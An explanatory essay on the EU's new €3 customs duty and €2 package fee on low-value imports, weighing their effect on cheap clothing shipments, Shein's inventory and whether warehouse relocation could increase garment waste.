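The EU used to let in parcels worth up to €150 without customs duty. Since July 1, 2026, it has charged €3 per item (Singsit, 2026, *EU applies €3 customs fee to low-value imports from outside bloc*). That adds 60% to the cost of a €5 top and 6% to the cost of a €50 coat. The duty doesn't depend on materials or durability, but it adds the largest percentage to the cost of the cheapest clothes, which people may also replace soonest.

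The duty had cut small parcels from China by 30–40% by late August, according to Euronews' *EU tax* (2026). A September Euronews headline, *EU halves cheap parcel influx in bid to rein in Chinese e-commerce* (2026), put the drop at half. The duty raised €224 million at Belgium's main entry point in its first seven weeks, according to The Irish Times' *EU’s small parcel fee targeting Chinese goods leads to drop in imports* (2026). At €3 each, that is the duty on about 75 million items.

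Fewer parcels don't necessarily mean fewer clothes. The figures also cover phone cases and toys, and some shoppers may have ordered early to avoid the duty. Sellers can also ship goods in bulk to European warehouses and pay ordinary duty, which is low on a cheap top because it is a percentage of the goods' value. Separating these effects would require comparing bulk clothing imports and sales in European shops over the same months.

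The EU added a second charge, a €2 fee on every package from November 1, as Euronews' *EU to impose €2 fee on all packages entering the bloc* (2026) reported. The duty, the package fee and the French penalty can now add €7 to the price of an €8 T-shirt sent alone from China to a French customer. If the customer orders five garments in one package, the package fee falls to 40 cents each, which gives shops a reason to encourage larger orders.

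Platforms that arrange direct sales from outside the EU will also lose a legal advantage, because the customs reform treats them as importers, according to Anadolu's *Cheap no more*. Any reduction in clothing waste would mostly be a side effect. The e-commerce analyst Juozas Kaziukenas told Anadolu that the changes focus on removing the platforms' price advantage, while Lea Auffret of the consumer group BEUC stressed tax fraud and unsafe products.

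Reuters reports that the loss of duty-free access in the EU and the United States caused Shein's valuation to plunge before its shares began trading on September 1. The company's published accounts end in March, before the European duty began, but they cover the first months after the United States ended duty-free access. Shein's inventory rose by about 10% in the first quarter of 2026 and turned over slightly more slowly. Both changes would be expected if Shein were moving stock closer to its customers, though seasonal buying could also explain changes this small.

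Moving stock abroad could increase waste. Suppose the €30 style sells in four regions, where demand is independent and each region has an average of 250 and a standard deviation of 150. With one central warehouse, the company faces total demand with a standard deviation of 300, so it orders 1,237 garments and expects 274 leftovers. With a separate warehouse in each region and no transfers between them, it orders 1,475 and expects 548 leftovers. Tastes in different regions often change together, which would narrow the gap. Bulk shipping by sea would cut transport emissions, but the duty could still lead the company to make more clothes and sell slightly fewer.
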